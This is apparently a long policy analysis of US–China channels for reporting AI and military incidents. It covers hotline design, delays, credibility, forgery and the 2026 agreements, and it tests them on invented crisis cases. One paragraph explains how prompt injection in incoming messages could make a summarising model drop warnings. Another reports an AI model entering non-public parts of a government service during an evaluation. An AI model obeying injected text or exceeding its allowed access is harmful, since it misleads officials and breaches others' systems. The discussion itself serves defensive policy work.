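Each government would build its own devices from a public design, using suppliers it trusts, so none would have to accept a device from a rival that it could not inspect. The 2020 plan used an existing operating-system core whose developers had mathematically proved that its code matched its specification. The network would carry encrypted traffic constantly, so a spy could not tell from a burst of activity that leaders had started talking.

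The project has moved much more slowly than its planners hoped. In 2020 they estimated that a first Puck prototype would take a year and cost 10 to 12 million dollars, and they planned to launch the network with nine to fourteen states within about two years. In April 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology still described CATALINK as a blueprint. It has published prototype code and held a workshop in Geneva in February 2026, and Switzerland and Germany have promised support through 2027. In an article written with the institute, the European Leadership Network describes the project as ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate, but none of them has publicly adopted it.

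Even a finished CATALINK would not solve the main problem with US–China communication, which is finding someone who is allowed to answer. Most AI incidents would probably happen in peacetime, when ordinary cables still work. CATALINK's device, the Puck, would also not always be switched on, which is a serious drawback when a message is urgent, such as just after a drone has opened fire.

An AI incident line could still borrow its hand-delivered keys, simple devices and receipts. It should automatically confirm both when a message reaches the other side's device and when somebody reads it, because a nervous officer might leave the message unopened.

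### How long a message takes

The table compares a well-prepared line with some of the worst delays on record. The two columns come from very different events, so they show a range rather than a forecast.

| Step | With preparation | Without preparation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator detects the event | Seconds to minutes | Hours or longer | Rough estimates for the six AI crisis paths |
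| The operator's staff confirm it | 6 minutes | About 48 hours, including clearance | US false alarm, 1979; India's stray missile, 2022 |
| The sender gets clearance | No delay with standing authority | Counted above | Proposed rule |
| Translation, sending and reading | 10 minutes | 11.5 hours | Nautilus Institute; Khrushchev's letter, 1962 |
| The recipient gets clearance to answer | No delay for an automatic receipt | 12 hours to several days | Aircraft collision, 2001; embassy bombing, 1999 |

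In the best case, the other side would read the message about 16 minutes after the operator noticed the event, within the 30-minute limit in the sample clause. But the ten-minute figure for CATALINK is an estimate that assumes the recipient and their device are ready. The defence telephone link is far slower. China Brief lists four stages in setting up a call, from the first notification to the conversation itself, and each needs bureaucratic approval.

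The next table compares those 16 minutes with how quickly several kinds of crisis unfold, assuming the operator notices each event as it begins.

| Event | Time available | What a message after 16 minutes could do |
|---|---|---|
| Two automated systems react to each other | Seconds | Help to end the exchange |
| An uncrewed boat heads for a frigate 5 km away at 40 knots | About 4 minutes | Affect the response |
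| A submarine launches a missile near its target | Often 10 to 15 minutes | Probably arrive after the missile lands |
| A land-based missile crosses between continents | About 30 minutes | Arrive with about 14 minutes left |
| An intruder moves from one computer in a network to the next | 48 minutes on average for criminals in 2024, but 51 seconds in the fastest case | Sometimes arrive before the damage spreads |
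| A government puts its bombers on alert after a false warning | Hours | Stop the other side from raising its own alert |

After an accidental missile launch, a message might persuade the other side's leaders to wait until the missile lands instead of launching their own before it does. The message would have to arrive in less than fourteen minutes, because the leaders would need some of that time to decide and to send an order. India and Pakistan would have even less time.

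Outside nuclear war, a message usually needs to arrive before the other side decides whether to retaliate. In June 2019, President Trump called off strikes on Iran about a day after Iran shot down a US drone. A message that took an hour to arrive would have been too late to save the drone but early enough to influence the decision on whether to strike. If a US drone killed Chinese sailors, a quick explanation could reach China's leaders before they chose a response.

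A message is most useful when a crisis develops slowly, such as after a false warning or when someone forges evidence. Its main weakness is that the operator may not know anything has happened. If a software agent enters a rival's network and nobody notices for 11 days, sending the message ten minutes faster makes no difference. The rival would probably ask about the intrusion before the operator reported it, so the line has to handle questions as quickly as reports.

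### When machines move faster than messages

AsiaOne reports that Jiang also worries that two countries' defensive software could escalate an automated cyber exchange before people can intervene. No message between governments could interrupt an exchange that takes seconds, but the governments can discuss some matters in advance.

The militaries could agree on a list of numbered messages and translate them beforehand. Code 14, for example, might mean "We have lost control of an uncrewed boat and have ordered no attack." The recipient's device would immediately display the message in the recipient's language. If this cut the time for translation, sending and reading from ten minutes to two, the total time would fall from 16 minutes to eight. A code for "We are checking" could be sent before the operator had confirmed anything, and might arrive within about two minutes.

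Agreed codes also reduce the risk of misreading. In Steins's account of the February 2018 clash in Syria, Russia used the line to warn US forces to leave a position. The Americans replied that they were staying, but Russia misread their intent and went ahead with the attack. A code for "Our forces are in this position and will defend it" could not have made Russia call off the attack, but it would have left less doubt about what the Americans intended.

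An uncrewed craft can warn people nearby much faster than a headquarters can. Under the international rules for preventing collisions, a ship that cannot manoeuvre shows two red lights at night, one above the other. An uncrewed boat could show an agreed light and broadcast a radio signal as soon as it lost contact with its operators. A frigate's captain would see the warning within seconds and might first try to turn away. An attacker could fake the signal, so the captain would still have the right to defend the ship.

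Agreed pauses do not depend on a message. The two militaries could program their drones to stop approaching, switch off their targeting radars and hold fire for ten minutes after an unexpected close encounter. This would work like the five-second trading halt of 2010, except that each side would have to trust the other's programming. The pause should therefore leave neither side more exposed than before, so neither may bring in more craft while it lasts.

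In cyberspace, both sides could require a person's approval before their defensive software acts outside their own networks. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues, according to AsiaOne, that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. It would be very difficult to check whether a rival was following either rule. But a rule that slows down the first move gives a message more time to arrive than any improvement to the hotline.

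### Why a rival would believe it

Suppose the government whose ship was hit thinks, before receiving any message, that there is a 30 per cent chance the incident was an accident. It expects the operator to send a message saying "accident" after 90 per cent of real accidents and 30 per cent of deliberate attacks.

Out of 100 such incidents, 30 would be accidents and 70 would be attacks. The government would receive 27 honest messages and 21 false ones, so a message would raise the probability it assigns to an accident to 27 out of 48, or 56 per cent. If the operator also had to provide evidence or visibly stand down its forces, and attackers did this only 5 per cent of the time, the number of false messages would fall to 3.5 and the probability would rise to 27 out of 30.5, or 89 per cent.

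The starting belief matters too, as the table shows.

| Belief in an accident before the message | After a message alone | After a message with evidence or a stand-down |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 67% |
| 30% | 56% | 89% |
| 50% | 75% | 95% |

Whether a 56 per cent chance of an accident is enough to justify holding back depends on how bad each mistake would be. A leader who thinks retaliating for an accident is as bad as ignoring an attack should hold back if the chance of an accident is above 50 per cent. One who thinks ignoring an attack is four times as bad would need that chance to be above 80 per cent, so a message alone would not be enough.

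Receiving no message also makes an accident seem less likely. With the original figures, only three of the 52 incidents without a message would be accidents, so the estimated probability of an accident would fall from 30 to about 6 per cent. An operator that had not yet noticed its own accident would therefore appear to have acted deliberately.

These figures are all illustrative, because nobody knows how often governments falsely claim that an attack was an accident. A government that attacks to intimidate its rival wants the rival to know the attack was deliberate, so it has little use for an excuse. One secretly testing the rival's defences would almost always want one. If such attackers sent the message as often as honest operators did, the recipient would learn nothing from it, and belief would stay at 30 per cent.

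An agreement could make deliberate attacks more attractive by giving attackers an official way to make excuses. The Washington Times (2020) reported fears among military and intelligence officials that new crisis lines with China could become tools of attack or deception. Attackers already have many ways to deny responsibility, so the additional danger is probably small, provided that a false excuse has consequences later. Godek and Elmgren propose that officials consult after each incident and review what happened. If a government could not support its story in that review, others would be less likely to believe its next one.

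A false explanation can make later true ones harder to believe. In May 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 spy plane, American officials said that a weather research aircraft had strayed off course. Khrushchev then revealed that he had the pilot and the wreckage. When another U-2 strayed over Soviet territory during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the American explanation that it had strayed was true, but Khrushchev brought up the 1960 flight in his letter complaining about the new one.

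Repeated excuses should also arouse suspicion. If one side's visible accidents are independent and average one every two months, three or more would occur in the same week by chance only about once in 4,000 weeks. But AI accidents may not be independent, since a faulty update could make every drone of the same type misbehave on the same day. Three honest reports would then look like a campaign. The operator could reduce that suspicion by grounding the whole type after the first accident.

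### Evidence that gives little away

Actions can be more convincing than documents, and they often reveal less. An operator can recall its other craft, turn off their radars, keep them away from the area for a day and let the rival watch. This is persuasive if the rival fears a larger attack, because a real attacker would lose its advantage by withdrawing. It is less persuasive if the rival suspects a deliberate single shot or a test of its defences, because the attacker might already have what it wanted. The 5 per cent figure would be too optimistic in that case.

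The operator can also share information that the rival could mostly collect itself, such as the craft's track, the time it left its planned route and the time it fired. A gap between the planned and actual routes supports the operator's account without revealing how the AI model works. The rival might ask for the model's records or its software, but few militaries would agree, and engineers would take far too long to interpret them.

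A military could prepare stronger evidence in advance by creating a digital fingerprint of its drones' orders every hour and sending it to the rival. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the records, and the rival could not work out the orders from it. After an incident, the military would release only the orders to the craft involved, along with enough data for the rival to check them against the earlier fingerprint. A match would show that nobody had rewritten those orders afterwards, but not that the records were complete, because a commander planning a secret attack could give the order another way.

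Making evidence compulsory would be unfair to some honest operators. Suppose operators can provide convincing evidence for only half of the accidents they report, perhaps because in the other half the craft sank or was on a secret mission. When they provide it, the rival's belief in the report still rises from 30 to 79 per cent. But if the rival expects evidence and receives none, that belief falls to about 20 per cent. An agreement should therefore require an immediate first notice and allow evidence to follow later, without treating its absence as an admission.

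### Forged messages

Impostors have reached leaders without sophisticated technology. *Playing Telephone* (Walker, 2022) lists 20 successful hoaxes, most by two Russian pranksters known as Vovan and Lexus. In March 2022, somebody claiming to work for the Ukrainian embassy emailed a British government department. By forwarding the request to the Ministry of Defence, officials there made it possible for a man posing as Ukraine's prime minister to hold a video call with the defence secretary, Ben Wallace.

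Synthetic voices and video make this kind of fraud more convincing. The workshop that Shoker and colleagues describe also considered interactive deepfakes, which can hold a conversation in another person's voice. They note that a third military power might exploit crisis communication between the other two. A forged message could persuade a government to ignore a real attack by calling it an accident, or could provoke an attack by making a threat.

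A text line can avoid relying on anyone's face or voice. If the two sides have exchanged secret keys in person, the sender's device can use a key to encrypt each message and attach a short code calculated from its contents. The recipient's device repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. A forger without the key would have practically no chance of guessing the right code. The system should also number and date each message, so that the recipient can detect an old one that someone has recorded and sent again.

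Because both governments hold the same key, either could have created a given message, so neither could use the code to prove to a third country who wrote it. That makes it harder to embarrass the sender by publishing the exchange, which may encourage frankness. But a government could also publish a fake message, and outsiders could not expose it by checking the code.

A key shows that a message came from the right device but not who typed it. Steins proposes adding biometric checks, such as a fingerprint or an iris scan. He rates voiceprints as the easiest to misuse and iris scans as the most secure. Each government should check its own staff and keep their biometric data to itself, because a recording of an officer's voice could help a rival forge it. The Nautilus Institute also suggests distress codes that an operator could use to warn that someone had compromised the system.

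### Using AI on the line

AI translation could save several minutes, but a small error could change the meaning of a message. For example, it could turn "We did not order the boat to approach" into "We ordered the boat not to approach." The sender would not see the mistake, and the recipient would have no reason to suspect one if the translation were fluent.

Translation can also be a political choice. The US ambassador wrote that Americans were "very sorry" about the Chinese pilot's death in a letter meant to end the dispute over the aircraft collision in April 2001. The Chinese government used a translation that could mean a deep apology, while Washington insisted that it had not apologised. Both governments could accept the letter, and China released the US crew. Software that aimed for the most accurate translation might have removed the ambiguity that made the deal possible.

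The two sides should therefore always send the original text and let the recipient's own translators decide what it means. A machine translation could appear beside it, clearly labelled as a rough draft, while a person checked it. The first notice would not need a machine translation if it used codes that both sides had translated in advance.

Letting a language model draft messages is riskier. Asked to explain an incident, it might fill a gap with a plausible but unconfirmed cause. If the rival later found the cause to be false, it would have reason to doubt the true parts of the message too. A model would also save little time on the first notice, because a duty officer can enter the time, place and type of craft on a form about as quickly as someone could carefully check a draft.

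If a language model summarises incoming messages, a rival, or a spy with access to the line, could hide instructions in the text that cause the model to leave out a warning or exaggerate a threat. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The simplest protection is to keep language models off the device that receives the messages and have the duty officer read the original before any software summarises it.

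## The agreements under negotiation in 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China announced two arrangements that could help them manage an AI incident. Their armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication, although the official descriptions of it do not mention AI. Their governments would also set up a channel for AI incidents, which the official descriptions do not link to the armed forces. Ten weeks later, on 5 December, there was no public report that officials had signed the memorandum or opened the channel.

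### What the two governments announced

President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's list of the results in eight numbered points. The seventh sets up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange planned for November, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The military memorandum is not among the eight, but a closing paragraph records that the two militaries agreed to conclude it "as soon as possible".

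Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, also reported the AI dialogue and the memorandum separately. Its *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) does not mention the armed forces, and its report on the memorandum, published thirteen minutes later, does not mention AI. The negotiators may have discussed AI in private, but none of these texts shows that the memorandum will cover it.

The White House published its own account in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the fact sheet calls the forum a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and describes the channel as one for "SI incidents". President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House said both sides had agreed to use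 his term, but the Chinese list has only "AI". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, cites China's Foreign Ministry for the military memorandum and calls the ministry's one-page statement light on details.

As the visit ended, Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology noted that the two presidents had not reached a formal AI agreement. The lists published the next day did not add one. They commit the governments to more negotiation but do not require any official to send a message.

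Lonergan adds that the AI dialogue and channel would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of AI power between them, and that they include no means of enforcement or verification. She therefore judges them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, which is the right standard, though a lenient one. An arrangement that restricts the parties so little should be quick to finish, so a long delay would suggest that at least one government does not much want it.

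### The military memorandum

The memorandum is part of a series of talks that began before anyone proposed an AI channel. Days before Xi's visit, The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that the two sides were discussing better communication channels. The two militaries then held the fourth meeting of their Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

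Cynthia Carras, who directs policy on China, Taiwan and Mongolia at the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), met Senior Colonel Wang Wei, a deputy bureau director in the Chinese military's office for international cooperation. The department's summary, which appears in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), describes a discussion of "additional channels" and of ways to communicate "expediently and effectively". Those are sensible subjects because the existing defence telephone link is slow. The summary mentions neither AI nor a memorandum.

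China's defence ministry spokesperson, Chen Xi, said on 13 November that the officers had discussed how to carry out what the presidents had agreed and how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation (Global Times, 2026). The presidents' agreements presumably include the memorandum, but Chen did not name it or mention AI.

The negotiators hoped to settle the text before the leaders met in Shenzhen later that month, according to the Profile article that blamed the slow pace on disagreements inside the US administration. The article is second-hand and relies on unnamed sources. If it is accurate, the delay came from Washington, whereas most explanations of unanswered military calls concern Beijing. Drafters would then need to account for disagreements within the US government as well as Chinese caution.

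Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither side announced a signing. The next obvious occasion for one is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the two presidents expect to meet for the fourth time this year. A visit by defence officials could be another. The question Chen answered on 13 November cited reports that the US defence secretary and the American commander in the Pacific might soon travel to China, but Chen said only that the two defence establishments were coordinating dialogues at different levels.

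Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, sees the emphasis on working-level military contacts as an effort to make the stability between the two leaders "more durable and institutionalized". The November meeting, held within six weeks of the summit, gives that view some support. But Carras and Wang Wei hold mid-level posts. They can draft a text and keep discussing it between summits, but neither could commit a president or the Central Military Commission to answering a call.

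The wording of the memorandum's trigger matters much more than whether "AI" appears in the title. If the trigger were based on an incident's effects, the memorandum could cover AI incidents without mentioning AI. A narrower memorandum on encounters between ships and aircraft would not cover a false missile warning or a software agent that had entered a military network.

### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

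The idea for the AI talks came from different officials. In May 2026, during a summit in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In September, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. Lonergan recounts that US officials there proposed a dialogue through which each government would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI talks as part of that month's consultations on trade and the economy.

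On 10 November, Bessent described a broader purpose for the dialogue, which he said should guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to the Reuters report in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release.

Over six months, the aim had grown from keeping powerful models away from criminals to preventing misunderstandings between governments. A government loses little by warning its rival about a stolen model, because the warning concerns a common enemy. But to report that one of its own models has broken into the rival's network, it has to admit a failure to the country most likely to exploit it. Governments could therefore use a channel for years to share warnings about stolen models and still fail to use it when one of their own models caused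 an incident.

Putting the talks under economic officials has an advantage, because China has often suspended military contacts while trade talks continued. But it also exposes the AI channel to disputes over trade and technology. At the September summit, the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails that might weaken the American lead.

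Bessent's remarks show how hard it may be to keep the incident channel neutral. On 20 November he called leading American AI companies the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If an American official used the channel a week later to ask about one of those models, the Chinese recipient would probably read the question as an accusation.

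#### Whether the November exchange took place

The next exchange is due "in November 2026" according to the Chinese text and "by November" according to the American one. When a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October for the date and whether senior officials would attend, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the "competent department" without naming it, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had still not announced a date by 17 November. A caption in Abiri's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published a week later in the Chinese magazine Caixin, still described the exchange as planned for November.

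As of 5 December, there was no public report that the exchange had taken place. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Trump said afterwards that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Washington might count that conversation as the promised exchange, but it could not have replaced a meeting of specialists, because presidents do not settle which office answers a message at night or what the message should contain.

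Missing a date by a few weeks would not matter much. It would be more worrying if the talks lapsed like the AI dialogue that the two governments opened in Geneva in May 2024, which met only once before President Biden left office.

#### What counts as an incident

The clearest public agenda for the talks came from the Chinese side. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, wrote in early October that negotiators had run short of time in September and had left the details for November. Its article, published on Wallstreetcn as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, recommends that the two countries first agree on what a major risk is and when a model is seriously out of control, and then decide which incidents a government must report, how soon, with what information, and what should happen if it fails to report. It also recommends giving other countries a say in AI governance.

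Most of this reads like standard drafting advice. The demand for consequences goes further than the Cold War agreements did, since the 1971 and 1988 texts set no penalty for failing to give notice. Such a penalty would be hard to design because neither country would accept a judge, and a trade sanction for late reporting would give officials a reason to deny that an incident had happened.

Yuyuan Tantian does not speak for any ministry, and its examples are models that escape or go out of control. Bessent likewise spoke of incidents involving a country's "SI models". Both descriptions fit the most advanced general-purpose models but fit poorly with the small image classifier on an uncrewed patrol boat, which nobody would call a superintelligence. If such a boat turned towards a frigate, the event might count under the Chinese phrase "AI incidents". An American official who read "SI incidents"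 narrowly could conclude in good faith that it did not count and leave the military to report it, but nobody has signed the military's memorandum.

Even for advanced models, the threshold for reporting is unclear. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the model had instead entered a Chinese ministry's server without harming anyone, Chinese network defenders would have seen an intrusion from the United States, even though a private company caused it. The published descriptions of the channel do not make clear whether an American official should report such an event.

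Christopher LaRoche makes a similar criticism in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by EconoTimes. He argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a notice and no shared understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

### What the leaders have said about human control

Alongside the two instruments, both governments have made statements about keeping people in charge of AI, but these differ in scope and in how well the public record supports them.

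| Date | Wording | Where it comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | White House account of a meeting between Biden and Xi | Nuclear use |
| September 2026 | "AI must be kept under human control" | Chinese account of Xi's visit | All AI, with no military detail |
| 10 November 2026 | "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" | Bessent's speech in New York | A subject for future talks on advanced AI |
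| 20 November 2026 | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Bessent's television interview | Military decisions |

The 2024 pledge is the most precise of the four because it concerns a single decision. It has survived a change of US president. Like section 1638 of the US defence act, it does not cover the warnings and analysis that inform that decision.

Lonergan thinks China's statement of September 2026 echoes the earlier statement. The later sentence is far broader but promises much less, since almost any government could say that it keeps AI under human control. In his speech of 10 November, Bessent treated human judgement as a subject the Americans expected to discuss, but EconoTimes points out that China's public summary of the planned dialogue did not list it.

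Bessent then announced a much wider understanding after the Shenzhen meeting. In his CNBC interview, he described it in three ways: humans should take part in "any" military decision that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. The first rule would prohibit a ship's gun that automatically shoots at incoming missiles, while the third would allow an officer to launch an operation and then let drones choose their own targets.

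"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". An officer who approves a target after 20 seconds is involved in the decision, and so is a supervisor who could stop a swarm but sees only a summary of what it is doing.

The Reuters report in AsiaOne quotes no Chinese official, and China had not publicly confirmed the understanding by early December. For now it is best treated as one American official's account, given in an interview on American television, of a private conversation. Xi may well have agreed to something of the kind, because it fits what China said in September, but a commander in the Eastern Theatre Command cannot follow a rule that has been stated only in that interview.

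A broad promise of human involvement could make an accident harder to report. If both governments had publicly promised that a person takes part in every military decision, and a US drone then fired without an order, the American duty officer would have to report both an accident and a broken promise. The promise would also give the Chinese side more reason to think that somebody had ordered the shot. A rule that a report is not an admission of fault should therefore cover the broken promise as well as the accident.

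### Declarations that include other countries

Russia joined the United States and China in a declaration on nuclear risks on 19 November, after the first summit of the three presidents. The three countries repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no timetable. Arms Control Today does not report any mention of AI in the declaration.

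China last held nuclear arms control talks with the United States in November 2023, then declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. It has usually refused to negotiate until Washington and Moscow make deep cuts in their much larger arsenals. Xi's published remarks in Shenzhen left out that condition, but one omission is weak evidence of a new policy. Washington had also broken off its strategic talks with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so the new dialogue would resume both sets of talks.

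Vladimir Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anybody to comply. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but asked for "action on disarmament diplomacy". The summit did not include Britain and France, the other two recognised nuclear powers, or India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. If the three governments begin a dialogue, the channel for AI incidents would be a natural subject for it, because a false warning caused by AI could involve any of them.

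Larger meetings have produced more detailed principles, but fewer of the important countries have signed on. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration on human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, and testing. The United States and China did not. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by a large majority, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

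By Bessent's account of Shenzhen, Trump accepted a sweeping version of human control in conversation with Xi, nine months after the American refusal in Spain. If that account is accurate, a simple objection to human control probably doesn't explain the refusal. The administration may prefer to deal directly with its main rival, or it may accept a spoken understanding more readily than a text that others could cite against it. Either way, rules for AI incidents are more likely to start between two governments than at a conference of 85.

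### The two instruments against a drafter's checklist

The table compares what is public about the two instruments with the parts a complete agreement needs, and it also has a row for time limits.

| Item | Military memorandum | AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Not public | A serious incident involving an advanced model, with no definition |
| Content | Not public | Not public |
| Channel | The existing military lines, with "additional channels" under discussion | A direct link, which could be text or voice |
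| Offices | The negotiators are known, but not the duty offices | None named on either side |
| Timing | No time limit for messages | Prompt notice, with no time limit |
| Review | A working group that meets every year | A dialogue with no public schedule after November |

Only the yearly military meeting would pass without further work. The AI channel's trigger and review are only partly developed. A duty officer could act on either instrument today only by using the military lines that existed before September.

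The governments may have settled more in private. Some of the gaps in the table might remain even after a successful negotiation, because technical details can reasonably stay confidential. The basic duties should still be public, because otherwise a new administration could drop the practice without anyone noticing.

It is also too early to call the effort a failure. American and Soviet negotiators took six months to agree on the Washington–Moscow hotline, including details as fine as the cable route. At that pace, the US–China texts announced in late September would be ready in March 2027. If the US and China have settled nothing comparable by that spring, the lack of detail will be harder to excuse.

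Yuyuan Tantian argues that the two governments should define major risks first because they cannot coordinate without a shared definition. LaRoche's criticism also supports this order. But the hotline ran for eight years before the 1971 agreement listed any events to report, which suggests that a communication link can come before shared definitions. The governments could name an office and test a link within weeks, while definitions of AI risk could take years to negotiate, and the technology would change in the meantime.

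Starting with a link is risky if neither government has a duty to use it, because an accident could then be followed by silence, as India's stray missile was in 2022. The two governments could reduce that risk by agreeing on a short list of obvious cases in which they must use the link, such as a weapon that fires without an order or a model that enters a government network, and adding to it each year. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder this. Such exchanges would give the staff of a new AI office something to send before the first emergency.

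The most urgent repair is to close the gap between the two instruments. If a US uncrewed boat rams a Chinese patrol vessel because of a software error, an official at the AI channel may regard it as a military matter, while a military officer may find nothing about AI in the memorandum and wait for instructions. Both texts should therefore require each office to accept and pass on the other's messages. The presidents could approve that duty in Miami without agreeing on a definition of superintelligence.

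## Testing an agreement on five hard cases

A well-drafted memorandum would help most after an AI-enabled weapon had visibly done something wrong, and least when two armed forces frightened each other without anyone making an error. In each of the five invented cases below, the United States and China have signed a memorandum based on the sample clause, with its 30-minute limit for a first notice. Duty officers on both sides can send and acknowledge coded messages day and night. Either side may ask about a suspicious event, and each must explain any alert it raised because of a false warning. Officials meet annually to review the year's messages.

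### An uncrewed boat fires on a patrol ship

At 3:10 a.m. an uncrewed US boat in the South China Sea is out of contact with its operators. A Chinese coastguard ship turns a searchlight on it, and the boat's model classifies the light as gunfire. The boat fires on the ship and kills two sailors. Contact returns at 3:14, and the operators see that the gun has fired.

The duty to report begins at 3:14, because firing is on the list of events that a party must always report. The Chinese captain will probably sink the boat before any message arrives, but this does little harm because nobody is aboard. Beijing's decisions over the next few hours matter more. A well-prepared duty officer could get a notice through by about 3:30, giving the time and place and stating that Indo-Pacific Command did not order the shot and that similar boats are withdrawing with their guns locked.

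Beijing can watch the withdrawal on its own radar, so it does not have to rely on the apology alone. It still could not rule out a single deliberate shot. If nobody in China acknowledges the notice, the Americans should withdraw the boats anyway and repeat the message to the ship by radio.

A rule on who may fire could have prevented the shot, but the memorandum could not have. In his reply to Sisson, Colin Kahl proposes that both countries require a person's approval before any weapon fires in a routine peacetime encounter. Under that rule, a boat that had lost contact would have held its fire. Naval officers would object that an enemy could jam the link and seize the boat without being fired on. That risk is real, but losing an uncrewed boat in peacetime is better than killing a foreign crew. A harder objection to answer is that nobody can tell from outside whether a gun needs human permission.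 Sun Chenghao, another respondent, adds that the human role in many such systems amounts to formal approval.

### A warning system reports a launch that did not happen

A classifier in China's missile warning system reports two missiles from a US submarine in the Philippine Sea. They would land in about 12 minutes, and the alert takes up to four of those minutes to reach a command centre.

China does not know that the alarm is false, while the United States knows it has launched nothing but cannot see the alarm. Neither has a duty to report, because nothing has happened yet that the other side could notice. The useful message is therefore one from China asking whether the United States has launched anything.

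Washington and Moscow once prepared for this situation. Their 1971 agreement prescribed no wording, but a protocol of September 1976 added six coded messages. The protocol may have stayed entirely secret until 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). "ATOM 222" meant that warning systems had detected unidentified objects and that the sender wanted "urgent clarification". The recipient then had to send whatever relevant information it had. The US Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis* (1977) estimated that staff could transmit a short message within five minutes of the president's approval, and that translating a Soviet message took about ten minutes. The codes made translation unnecessary, but sending a message still required the president's approval.

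Some alarms left less time than that. On 3 October 1979 the Pentagon woke Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, to report a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. Odom later wrote that he wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes". Five weeks later, during the false alarm of 9 November, he woke his superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and reported 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Brzezinski was a minute away from calling President Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launch. A question to Moscow could hardly have brought a useful answer in that time.

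Suppose that in the invented case Beijing does ask, and a US duty officer replies within two minutes that the United States has launched nothing. A government that had launched would send the same reply, so it should change few minds, though it might be enough to convince officers who already doubted the alarm. If no reply came, that would look like confirmation of an attack, even if the American officer was only checking with the submarine command. Chinese officers would do better to rely on a second set of sensors than on a reply or the lack of one.

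The memorandum is more useful once the alarm is over. If China had moved missile launchers in response, it would have to tell Washington why. In 1979 Moscow had no such explanation when the American press reported the false alarm. Brezhnev (1979) asked in *Oral Message by L. I. Brezhnev to President Carter*, "What kind of mechanism it is which allows a possibility of such incidents?" In *Memorandum From the Military Assistant*, Odom saw the message as "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign" that might affect NATO's coming decision on new nuclear missiles in Europe. The US reply used the words "inaccurate and unacceptable", and Moscow answered that the reply was not satisfactory. A prompt American notice would have left less to quarrel about, though an official as suspicious as Odom might have dismissed a Soviet notice as propaganda too.

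During the alarm, longer decision times would help far more than a message. A government that does not plan to launch before enemy missiles land can investigate an alarm before responding. Critics have long attacked prompt launch as an accident risk, but successive US administrations have kept the option, according to records published by the National Security Archive. The main argument for it is that a leader who waits may lose the land-based missiles or the ability to order their use. That argument is stronger for China, which depends more on land-based missiles, than for the United States, whose submarines at sea would survive a first strike. Washington could therefore lengthen its decision time at less risk than Beijing.

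### Both sides take precautions and nothing malfunctions

After the American false alarms of 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who detected a US alert might raise their own alert level and start a chain reaction. An official would say only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Such a chain reaction could also begin without a false alarm.

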